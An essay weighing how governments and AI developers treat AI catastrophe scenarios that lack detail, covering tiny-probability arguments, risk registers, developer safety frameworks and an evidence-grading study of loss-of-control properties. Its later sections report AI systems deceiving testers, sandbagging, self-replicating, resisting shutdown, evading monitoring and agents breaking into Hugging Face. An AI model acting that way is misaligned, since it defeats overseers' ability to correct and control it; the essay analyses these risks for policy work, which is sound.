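Losses from disasters probably have a fat tail, since the worst wars and pandemics killed far more people than typical ones did. A large estimate of losses is therefore not suspicious just because it is large. But estimates for thin scenarios are usually very rough, and a fat tail doesn't make them more reliable.

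People also disagree about the prior. Another commenter, David Barry, took a figure of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed that this put the treatment in the top 5% of charities. He calculated that we should expect a typical charity to save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. The right comparison group is much less clear for AI catastrophe.

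The correction can also raise an estimate. Ord said he would adjust a raw figure upwards when it was below average. A sceptic's figure of one in five million is as rough as a pessimist's 50%, and the same correction would raise it towards whatever prior the sceptic accepts.

A person who has already corrected a number shouldn't correct it again. But GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that people should be more hesitant to act on a number when they are less sure of the reasoning behind it. It objects that simply acting on the corrected number would treat a number based on shaky reasoning just like the same number based on good reasoning.

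Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses one possible justification for giving thin scenarios less weight, the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. Suppose ten precautions are each worth 10, and the estimates have a typical error of 10. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 25 on average. A government choosing among many dangers should therefore expect the ones at the top of its list to be overrated, especially those with the roughest estimates.

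Karnofsky gives another reason, based on incentives. If donors went only by the estimated benefit, charities would do best to announce an impressive programme and withhold any details that might lower the estimate. People who warn about dangers would have a similar incentive to keep their scenarios vague. Giving more weight to warnings that others can check discourages vagueness, though it is unfair to authors who leave details out because publishing them would be dangerous.

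### Probabilities too small to bother with

Another proposal is to ignore a danger altogether if it is improbable enough. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, he says, people will needlessly take gambles that almost certainly leave them poor and close to death. The philosopher Martin Smith notes that people ignore small risks all the time in daily life, though doing so is controversial in official risk management.

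In Tiny Points of Vast Value's *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen lists three very different proposals for the cut-off. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because he took that to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, which reasonable people don't worry about. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for similar reasons. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks people may reasonably choose different thresholds.

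Most estimates of AI risk are well above the thresholds of Buffon, Condorcet and Monton. Ord's estimate is 1 in 10. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave a final estimate of 0.12%, or about 1 in 830, which is still 12 times Buffon's threshold. Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, but 400 million times Monton's. So a person who rejects Pascal's mugging can still take AI risk seriously. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticises the way people now use the term "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines low odds with huge stakes.

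The probabilities need a defence, though. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone answers a challenge to a claim by saying that it surely deserves at least 1%, and that 1% is enough when the stakes are so high. This reply adds no significant evidence for the claim. That is a good objection to anyone who gives a thin scenario 1% just because 1% sounds modest, since 1% is a high probability for most things that somebody could describe in a sentence.

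Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that people sometimes have good reasons to round a low credence down to zero when it mostly reflects their ignorance. Someone can calculate a one-in-a-million chance of winning a lottery by counting tickets, but someone who gives the same odds that an undescribed machine will end the world may have had no idea and written down a small number. This version of the proposal probably bears most directly on thin scenarios.

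But ignorance about a small probability can also be a reason to raise it. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the chance of a disaster is one in a million, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The overall probability is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the figure she thinks most likely. Rounding down is easier to defend when there is no serious argument that the higher figure could be right.

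Kosonen thinks the strongest form of the objection is that, even if the danger is likely enough to matter, the probability of making any difference to it is too small. Kosonen replies with an example in which several defence systems each have only a tiny chance of stopping an asteroid, but enough of them together would very probably succeed. If every operator ignores tiny probabilities, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. But the probability of stopping it is no longer tiny once the operators consider what they can do together. People working on AI can reason in the same way.

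Any cut-off also has the odd consequence that whether a danger falls below it depends on how finely we divide the danger up. Kosonen points out that the chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055 is tiny, and so is the chance for every other hour, but it would be mad to ignore all of them. This favours thin scenarios, since "AI causes human extinction somehow" may be above the cut-off even if every detailed story is below it.

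Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that choosing a different threshold would not solve the problem. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade seems clearly worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them he has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra life. We must therefore accept long-shot gambles like his final ticket, refuse to lower a probability very slightly however large the gain, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

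They also examine a more careful version that mostly ignores the very best and very worst outcomes instead of every improbable one. Near its threshold, it ranks a chance of helping one person at least as high as a very slightly smaller chance of helping 10⁸⁰ people.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends ignoring tiny probabilities against these objections. It recommends reducing their weight smoothly towards zero instead of cutting them off suddenly, and considering repeated choices together. For example, driving one mile carries about a one-in-a-billion chance of death, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so people shouldn't decide whether to wear a seat belt one mile at a time. The essay doesn't conclude that people should ignore AI risk. It cites conservative estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in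 100,000, and argues that this probability is implausibly high to use as a cut-off. This approach would deny funding only to a researcher whose work might reduce the risk by 1 in 10²⁰.

### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

Tyler Cowen has little interest in such calculations. *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen 2023) argues that nobody can predict the medium- or long-term effects of a radically new technology. Nobody foresaw what fire or the printing press would lead to. The press made the scientific revolution possible, but it also contributed to religious wars and spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still want it. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. Extinction from AI is then a distant possibility, but so is every other future, and he doesn't think the possibility of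 extinction should impress us much.

He adds that arguing about the subject makes people too pessimistic, because it is easier to destroy than to create, and easier to describe destruction ("boom!") than to explain how a complicated society will hold together. This is a fair warning, and it fits Tom's difficulty in picturing how people would keep control of AI. But "boom" is itself an extremely thin scenario, and many people who look for the steps leading to it find them just as hard to imagine.

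Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. He accused Cowen of arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine. Alexander wasn't sure what the best version of the argument was, so he answered three versions.

The first argument, that things that kill everyone are so rare that we need strong evidence before expecting one, depends on which past events we compare AI to. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. We would have no idea what was going to happen and no record of such visits from which to calculate a rate, but we wouldn't conclude that the ship was harmless. With AI, someone could say that a hundred major inventions have failed to kill humanity, so the rate is about 0%. Someone else could say that more intelligent species have replaced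 their predecessors about a dozen times in human evolution, so the rate is about 100%. Deciding which comparison fits AI is as hard as the original question.

In the second argument, extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes, so it gets a probability of 1%. The aliens might be missionaries or scientists, they might be looking for uranium, or they might be dead. Anyone who wants a lower probability can add more outcomes. This method works only if the outcomes are equally likely, and there is no reason to think they are.

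The third is that we should assume the chance is zero until someone proves otherwise. Alexander compares this to doctors saying in early 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people, because nobody had yet studied whether it could.

Alexander's replies defeat the argument he describes. Many remote scenarios can add up to a large risk of catastrophe, as the twenty routes did in the earlier calculation. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* makes the related point that engineers can predict that a particular reactor design might melt down, even if it is impossible to predict what a new source of energy will do to society.

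Alexander's rule is open to a similar objection, because ignorance doesn't determine how to divide up the possibilities. He says that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should give it 50%. But a person who is equally ignorant about whether bloxors are greeblic, striped or square could use the same reasoning to give each a third. Alexander doesn't derive his own 33% for extinction from ignorance, and he asks Cowen to give a number and defend it.

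Cowen isn't consistently agnostic, either. He expects the good effects of AI to considerably outweigh the bad, and thinks it could extend American power and help with other existential risks. If nobody can foresee the consequences, that undermines his predictions as well as the pessimists'. His comparison with the printing press also suffers from survivorship bias, since nobody would be left to cite a technology that had wiped everyone out.

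Cowen's best argument is that we have no safe alternative, unlike a passenger who can stay on the ground when unsure whether a plane can land safely. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so a country that refuses AI will face upheaval and may get nothing in return. He also doubts that governments could cooperate to stop AI, and sees no reason to wait for China to build it first. This argument doesn't require extinction to be unlikely. Someone who puts its probability at 33% could still accept that slowing down would do little good. Cowen also supports research on making AI systems do what people intend and has funded some of it, so he and Alexander disagree less about such research than about slowing down.

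### Not knowing whether an action will help

A precaution can also make things worse. Teaching AI systems to follow instructions makes them safer to use, but it also makes them easier to sell, which may bring more powerful systems sooner. Philosophers call this kind of uncertainty about an action's overall effects cluelessness, and Hilary Greaves distinguishes a simple form from a complex one. In a simple case, such as helping a stranger across the road, you slightly delay the traffic and may change who meets whom for centuries, but you can ignore those effects because you have no reason to expect them to be bad rather than good. In a complex case, you have reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them.

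Suppose a fund for AI research would lower the risk of catastrophe by between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points by making systems safer, and raise it by between 0.1 and 0.4 points by making them arrive sooner. The net effect could range from a 0.2-point reduction to a 0.3-point increase. A person who won't pick one number within each range can't say whether the fund does more good than harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists such imprecise probabilities as one of four major challenges to the standard theory of rational choice.

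Unawareness makes it harder to compare actions, because their most important effects may be ones nobody has thought of. In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni argued that people who want to do the most good for everyone, including in the far future, are so unaware of the consequences of their actions that they often can't say one action is better than another.

If this is right, it isn't a reason to discount thin scenarios in particular. It applies equally to doing nothing, since a government can't foresee the consequences of declining to fund the research either. It also applies to precautions against well-understood dangers, such as nuclear war, because preventing a war changes the next thousand years just as unpredictably.

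Cluelessness is also less of a problem over shorter periods. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) builds two models in which it is harder to make a predictable difference to the more distant future. The results are mixed. The case for giving priority to the far future looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. But a person can care about a danger that might kill her children in 2050 without giving any weight to the far future.

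Some actions also have more predictable effects than others. Recording what AI agents do is unlikely to raise the risk of a catastrophe, although it could reveal business secrets or private data. Large grants and new laws can usually go wrong in more ways.

### Precautions that need no exact scenario

Dubber and Lazar complained that showing a catastrophe is conceivable doesn't help anyone decide what to do. This is often true when the decision is about a specific defence, such as repairing one piece of software, but several kinds of precaution work against many routes to catastrophe at once.

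Monitoring can catch problems that nobody imagined in advance. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged the agents' message board without staff having to foresee it, though an alert helps only if people act on it.

Another option is to take steps that people can undo. A hospital that lets an AI system schedule its operations can keep staff who know how to schedule them, and a company can release a new system to a thousand users before releasing it to a hundred million. These precautions don't require anyone to know what will go wrong, but they work only if people notice the harm while they can still go back.

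General resilience helps too. Spare transformers, offline copies of medical records and disease surveillance are useful whether an emergency comes from a hostile AI system, a criminal, a storm or a badly installed router.

Choosing between such precautions doesn't require a single forecast. In robust decision making, a method researchers at RAND developed, analysts test a plan in many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They look for a plan that does acceptably well in most futures instead of the best plan for the most likely one. The table gives a small example with invented losses, including the benefits people would lose by halting development.

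| Policy | No danger | Danger with early warning signs | Danger without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Monitor, and prepare to shut systems down | 10 | 110 | 810 |
| Halt development | 300 | 300 | 300 |

If the two kinds of danger are equally likely, monitoring has the lowest expected loss for anyone whose credence in danger is between about 2% and 64%, so someone at 5% and someone at 50% should both choose it. It can therefore be more useful to look for a policy that works well across a range of credences than to argue about which credence is correct.

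The table also shows how such methods can mislead. Some analysts choose the policy that people would regret least in the worst case. If the danger gives no warning, monitoring could turn out 510 worse than the best choice, while halting could turn out at most 300 worse, so this rule favours halting even if the odds against the danger are a million to one. The rule needs no probabilities, which may appeal to people who distrust them, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever decides which futures go in the table.

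Real problems have far too many possible futures to inspect by hand. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI risk strategy, describes a study with 14 uncertain features of the future, such as how fast AI improves and which region leads, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. The study reduced these to four by asking experts which values they expected and having a computer find clusters in the answers, so the four are only as good as the experts' forecasts. Looking at one feature at a time is simpler but misses how the features interact. For instance, we might prefer advanced AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, but if advanced AI turns out to be easy to make safe, getting its benefits sooner might be better.

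Convergence Analysis also suggests describing how people might succeed as well as how they might fail, because a strategy is easier to design when it aims at one outcome than when it has to avoid many. It wants these successes to last, since a plan that holds the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year would still leave about a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century.

### Hedging across dates

Thin scenarios usually lack a date, among other details. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord argues that people shouldn't pick a date. His median for AI that could transform the world is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years from now. He thinks everyone should have a similarly broad range, because well-informed people disagree so much and many are very uncertain themselves.

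Ord warns against two responses to uncertainty about timing. Officials may choose whichever date suits them because experts consider it possible. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts think that is possible too. Officials may also wait for the uncertainty to go away, but Ord thinks it probably won't until the events have begun, when only crude emergency measures will be left.

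Ord recommends hedging across the possible arrival dates of transformative AI. Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance that it arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. Ord thinks governments and academics should do more to prepare for an early arrival, when people will be least ready. He suspects that specialists in AI risk already put a lot of effort into early dates and may be neglecting work that takes longer.

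His example is writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive by then, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. Founding a research field or training students can also be worth starting, even if there is a fair chance that the results will come too late.

The date when transformative AI arrives can even determine whether a policy helps or harms. US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China might preserve an American lead if it arrives in 2028. But Ord says that by 2035 they may have pushed China into building a better chip industry of its own. A government that can't predict the date should be less keen on policies that work only in present circumstances.

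Ord also uses an analogy that applies to thin scenarios generally. Hikers who see a mountain disappearing into the clouds can't say exactly where the cloud will begin, but they know enough to take a rope, because they will see very little once they are inside the cloud.

### What a false alarm costs

If the danger turns out not to be real, the money spent on it could have been used for something else. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* estimates that saving a life with measures such as mosquito nets costs about $4,000, so $1 billion would save around 250,000 people. Its conservative figure for the same money spent on preventing catastrophe is a 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk. If the catastrophe would kall all 8 billion people now alive, that reduction would save about 80,000 of them on average. The nets are better unless we also count future generations, or the money reduces the risk more than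 three times as much as the conservative figure assumes. Someone can therefore take the danger seriously and still reasonably think that the next $1 billion should be spent on something else.

Restrictions have other drawbacks. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, objects that people who fear AI are too willing to limit freedom and strengthen the state to guard against a risk that is far from certain. The state would still have those powers if the risk turned out to be imaginary, and a government could use them against its critics. Delaying AI would also lead to more deaths if AI would have helped to cure diseases.

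False alarms also make people less likely to listen later. Ord expects some of this when 2027 ends, since many people heard of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. If AI takes longer to arrive, the people who warned about it may have lost their influence by the time their advice matters most.

The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on the precaution taken. Disease surveillance would still be useful if AI proved harmless, whereas a halt would lose the benefits of the halted systems. A government could limit that loss by giving a restriction an end date, so that its supporters have to argue for it again with newer evidence. But a year without incidents might mean that the danger was never real or that the restriction was working, and the people deciding whether to renew it may not be able to tell which.

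## How do governments and AI developers treat dangers without a clear scenario?

Governments keep registers of national risks, and AI developers publish lists of the dangerous abilities they test for. A danger that isn't on any list is unlikely to get a budget or a plan, so the rules for what gets listed matter a great deal for dangers that nobody can describe well.

### Making imagination a routine

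The 9/11 Commission found a failure of imagination. Because people don't expect imagination from bureaucracies, the Commission recommended "routinizing, even bureaucratizing" the use of imagination.

The commission described four steps that US intelligence agencies had developed in the decades after Pearl Harbor. Analysts think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack. They identify signs that the most dangerous kinds of attack are being prepared, and collect intelligence on those signs where they can. The government then adopts defences against these attacks, or at least measures that would give earlier warning. The commission thought that nobody had really tried these methods against terrorists before September 2001.

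Before the September 11 attacks, the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not analysed from the attackers' point of view how they might use an aircraft as a weapon. The 9/11 Commission believed such an analysis would soon have shown that the attackers needed somebody willing to die and able to fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been a sign to watch for, and the FBI's report of a suspicious flight student in Minneapolis might have alarmed the people who received it.

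To be useful here, the scenario only had to reveal a step that the attackers needed. It didn't have to be likely, or even very detailed. RAND's researchers similarly listed four abilities that an AI system would need to cause human extinction.

But an agency that routinely imagines dangers will come up with many scenarios, so it also needs a rule for deciding which ones to pursue. Richard Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of reported threats.

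### The worst reasonable case

The UK government uses such a rule in its National Risk Register. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. Experts from industry, charities and universities challenge the results. Officials rate each scenario's impact from 1 to 5 and place its likelihood in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. They consider the next two years for malicious risks and the next five for all others.

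The register includes a danger whose cause is unknown. "Disease X" is a future pandemic from an unidentified pathogen of unknown origin. Officials give it a likelihood of 5–25% and the highest impact score, and assume that up to half the population falls ill. Past pandemics have taught planners a good deal about what one does to hospitals, supply chains and staffing. The scenario therefore describes the cause in much less detail than the consequences, which are what planners need to know.

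Leaving out extreme scenarios can exclude most of the expected loss, though. Suppose an accident has a 4% chance of costing £1 billion and a 0.05% chance of costing £1,000 billion. The smaller accident adds £40 million to the expected loss and the larger one adds £500 million. A planner who leaves out the larger accident because it is highly unlikely is preparing for only 7% of the expected loss. This may be sensible for a county deciding how many sandbags to buy, but it would be a serious omission in a national assessment of AI.

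The UK government treats AI differently from disease X. The register's main entries are acute risks, meaning events such as floods or attacks that need an emergency response. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and assesses it by a separate method. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks. Officials responsible for acute risks must also show how AI could make those risks worse, for instance by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

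In February 2026 somebody asked in Parliament whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Replying for the government in *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) said that AI was already in the register as a chronic risk, and that the science and technology department's own AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios. The guide to the July edition still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, and its list of the most significant acute risks does not include losing control of AI.

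This classification suits the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and his co-authors describe, but it poorly suits a sudden takeover, which would be an emergency. The likelihood scale would not exclude a takeover. If Ord's 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century were spread evenly, it would come to about 0.5% in any five years, which is above the register's lowest band. Officials lack an event to describe, but they might manage without one if they wrote the scenario around its consequences, as they did for disease X.

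The government also plans for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, and keeps stockpiles and expert response teams. These preparations would help in a power cut caused by an AI system, but much less if the system also interfered with the response.

### Pricing an imaginary bomb

The US Treasury gives much more detail. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers have to estimate their losses from invented attacks, including the Atlanta car bomb. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce the instructions from the 2024 exercise, which give the site's coordinates, a wind of 5 to 10 miles an hour from the south-west, and a 90-degree wedge of the city over which the radioactive dust spreads. Insurers have to estimate property damage, the income businesses lose while they can't operate, and claims from injured workers. For those claims, they may assume that every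 employee in the area needs medical treatment and that there are no other costs.

These details let an insurer look up which of its customers are inside the wedge. An insurer could not do this if it were told only that "terrorists might attack a city with something radioactive", so the exercise leaves out scenarios without such details. But insurers are asked only to estimate their losses, so one that finds the car bomb far-fetched still has to do the calculation. This avoids much of the argument that stalls discussions of AI, where people often refuse to consider what a disaster would cost until they are persuaded that it could happen.

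Nearly all the details are also about the consequences. The instructions don't include who the attackers are, how they obtained the caesium or why the police failed to stop them. In a similar exercise for AI, insurers could estimate the cost of a fortnight without electricity in Atlanta caused by an AI system, without being told how the system did it. They could then find out whether a single failure would bankrupt them, but they wouldn't learn how to prevent it, because that depends on knowing how the system caused the blackout.

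### OpenAI's causal pathway

AI developers mostly want to prevent dangers, so they ask for more about the cause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an explicit condition of this kind. OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if the danger it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** it must be possible to identify a causal pathway from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can test for abilities that closely track the danger.
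- **Severe:** there is a plausible way for it to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or there would be no feasible way to put it right.

Three areas meet these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each, OpenAI defines a High threshold, at which a model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, at which it also needs them during development.

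OpenAI puts other worrying abilities into what it calls Research Categories. These include working for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming in tests, undermining safeguards, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a system copies itself, gathers resources and resists being shut down. Several of these are close to what people mean by loss of control. OpenAI says its threat models for long-range autonomy and for replication are not yet mature enough for closer tracking. It promises to develop them, work on better tests and publish summaries where it can. It is discounting these dangers in the sense that it is delaying most of the action on them, though it doesn't claim that they are improbable.

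OpenAI doesn't track every danger that is easy to picture. A nuclear explosion is among the easiest, but nuclear weapons are only a Research Category because OpenAI can't fully study them without access to classified information. OpenAI does track AI self-improvement, even though it describes the possible consequences as hard to predict, because the early steps are definite. One sign of the Critical level is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. In the next part of OpenAI's scenario, new abilities and risks appear faster than people can identify them, but OpenAI does not say which of them causes the disaster.

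That seems a sensible way to handle a scenario with few details, since developers can watch for its first steps without knowing how it ends. But it is hard to see why self-improvement has an identifiable pathway to severe harm while a system that copies itself and resists shutdown doesn't. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complains that this version of the framework downgrades or excludes key risk areas.

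The difference between the two lists has already mattered. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) recounts that in February 2026, safety experts said OpenAI had failed to apply required safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cyber attacks. These safeguards protect against a model that acts against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which this one hadn't shown. The framework mentions that condition only in its description of the risk, not in the safeguards themselves. So whether the safeguards applied depended on an ability for which OpenAI had set no measured threshold. By July, agents in the Hugging Face incident had reportedly worked on their own for days.

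OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks under the existing framework. No new version seems to have appeared by the start of December, so OpenAI apparently still requires a causal pathway.

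A developer can describe a danger in detail without having worked out what to do about it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework described Critical cyber attacks in some detail, but its only instruction under "safeguards" was to stop further development until OpenAI had specified some.

### Other developers' rules

OpenAI took its criteria partly from Meta, whose 2025 framework was stricter. Meta required both a causal pathway to a catastrophe and at least one threat scenario along that pathway that testers could simulate. This makes the rule easy to apply, but also more likely to cover dangers that can be tested in days or weeks than a gradual loss of human influence, which would be very hard to simulate.

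Google DeepMind's 2025 framework identified the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the fewest abilities a model would need to follow each one. Reaching such a set of abilities triggers further precautions. This method leaves out abilities that only an unforeseen path would require, although such a path may also require some that are already included. The company dealt separately, and more tentatively, with models that might reason their way around human control.

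In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic sorted models into levels of danger. It left the higher levels undefined to allow for dangers it couldn't yet describe, and promised to define each level before training models at the level below. This approach commits a company to think again at a set point, when it should know more, but it works only if the company notices that it has reached that point and keeps its promise. Developers revise these policies often, so some of the details have probably changed.

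### On the list before anyone has a scenario

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, reverses OpenAI's order by having providers identify risks before they write scenarios. Signatories that provide the most advanced models must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for other risks, and then write scenarios for each risk they have identified. A provider that can't think of a scenario for loss of control hasn't finished the work the code requires, whereas under OpenAI's criteria the same failure would be a reason not to track the danger closely.

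The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists several possible sources, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes to the model's goals, but doesn't require providers to show that these would lead to a catastrophe. It also lets providers judge how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. A provider could presumably technically comply with a few vague paragraphs, and it would be up to regulators to object.

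OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with the code and a California law, illustrates the effect. Loss of control is one of its four main categories, and OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of the harm. The framework's severity threshold, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, is also much lower than that of the *Preparedness Framework*.

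The framework sorts loss of control into three tiers. A model in the first tier can do complicated tasks but deceives people only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to. In the second, it works about as well as an expert and reliably evades several kinds of detection. In the third, it outperforms the best human experts in most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out that it is escaping control. OpenAI calls most of this exploratory. Because the tiers describe only what a model can do, deciding which tier it belongs in doesn't require a scenario of what happens next.

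OpenAI also says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. No one could apply this rule to every danger people can name, since they can rule out very few things completely. It works here because the threshold is already defined, and the only uncertainty is whether the model has crossed it.

The two documents overlap, and OpenAI (2026) describes the older one as still the foundation of its approach. But in 2025 OpenAI considered the threat model for one danger too immature, and a year later that danger had a category and three tiers, apparently mainly because the law required it. Researchers may have learned something in between, but the rule for which dangers to include clearly had a large effect.

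### Grading the evidence as "weakly plausible"

Regulators that list loss of control as a risk need to know how good the evidence for it is. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded 19 studies of whether AI systems have eight properties that could lead to loss of control. For each study, three of the researchers independently judged whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

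A study that clearly failed on any of these counted as "speculative". A study that mostly deserved caution led to a rating of "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible" for the property, depending on its findings. A mostly sound study could lead to "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The researchers then combined the studies of each property.

| Property | Grade |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
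| Reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | Weakly implausible |

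Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control as a whole to be weakly plausible. They stress that this grade rates the evidence and is not a probability. It is low mainly because the tests are artificial, not because researchers looked for these properties and found them missing. Only two studies covered autonomous replication, and their results conflicted. The grade for situational awareness was "highly implausible" under strict scoring but could rise to "weakly plausible" under generous scoring.

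Someone who hears "weakly plausible" and becomes less worried has probably misunderstood it. An artificial test can make a harmless system look deceptive, so a positive result should make a person only slightly more confident that the danger is real.

Uuk and colleagues conclude that weak evidence of a potentially catastrophic danger is a reason to look for better evidence, not to dismiss the danger. They recommend more realistic tests, independent testers and a system for reporting incidents, but warn against diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence. They argue that loss of control may look less well supported than dangers with simpler causes even when it is just as serious, and that regulators therefore shouldn't expect the same standard of evidence for every kind of risk.

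That last point is reasonable, but it makes the danger harder to argue against. Uuk and colleagues add that nobody may be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties responsibly, since it would mean letting a system actually try to escape. If so, the evidence will stay weak whether or not the danger is real, and gathering more will help only up to a point. A regulator who accepts this needs another way to decide when to stop worrying, such as stating in advance which results from the safer tests would be reassuring.

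The grading has other limits. The studies cover models released up to mid-2025, so they predate the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Uuk and colleagues also left out cases where people lose control by voluntarily handing over decisions. They chose studies partly by how influential the studies were, which probably favours striking results, so a more representative sample might have received an even lower grade.

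### What a scenario rule gains and misses

Demanding a scenario has advantages. Outsiders can check a stated pathway step by step, find the weakest step and ask what would prevent the harm. They can also hold a company to its own rule by publishing a pathway and asking why the company isn't tracking the danger. Without this demand, an agency has little basis for dismissing anyone with a frightening idea, and Clarke's thousands of warnings show how many such ideas there can be.

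The drawback is that dangers nobody has described go untracked. For example, suppose an agency receives 200 warnings, of which 10 are about real dangers. Six of the real ones and 20 of the others come with an identifiable pathway. If the agency follows up only those 26, it misses four real dangers. To find them, it would have to investigate the other 174 warnings. If each investigation costs 1 unit and each missed danger does 100 units of damage, it should investigate them all, because spending 174 units would prevent 400 units of damage. If each investigation costs 5 units, the other 174 would cost 870, so it should stop at 26.

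This is a good argument for keeping one list of dangers that have a pathway to harm, which get expensive safeguards, and a second list of those that don't, which get cheap research. OpenAI does roughly this. But the arrangement depends on somebody regularly moving dangers from the second list to the first, and a company has a commercial reason to do this slowly. At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff makes recommendations on the safeguards. The company's leaders, who are overseen by a board committee, can reject those recommendations.

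Some newer proposals don't require a scenario. At the start of December 2026, the Greek site InfoCom reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wanted companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability. They also suggested limits, which could change over time, on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Without relying on a particular scenario, they argue that people could lose control of even a system that shares its makers' aims if it were far beyond human understanding.

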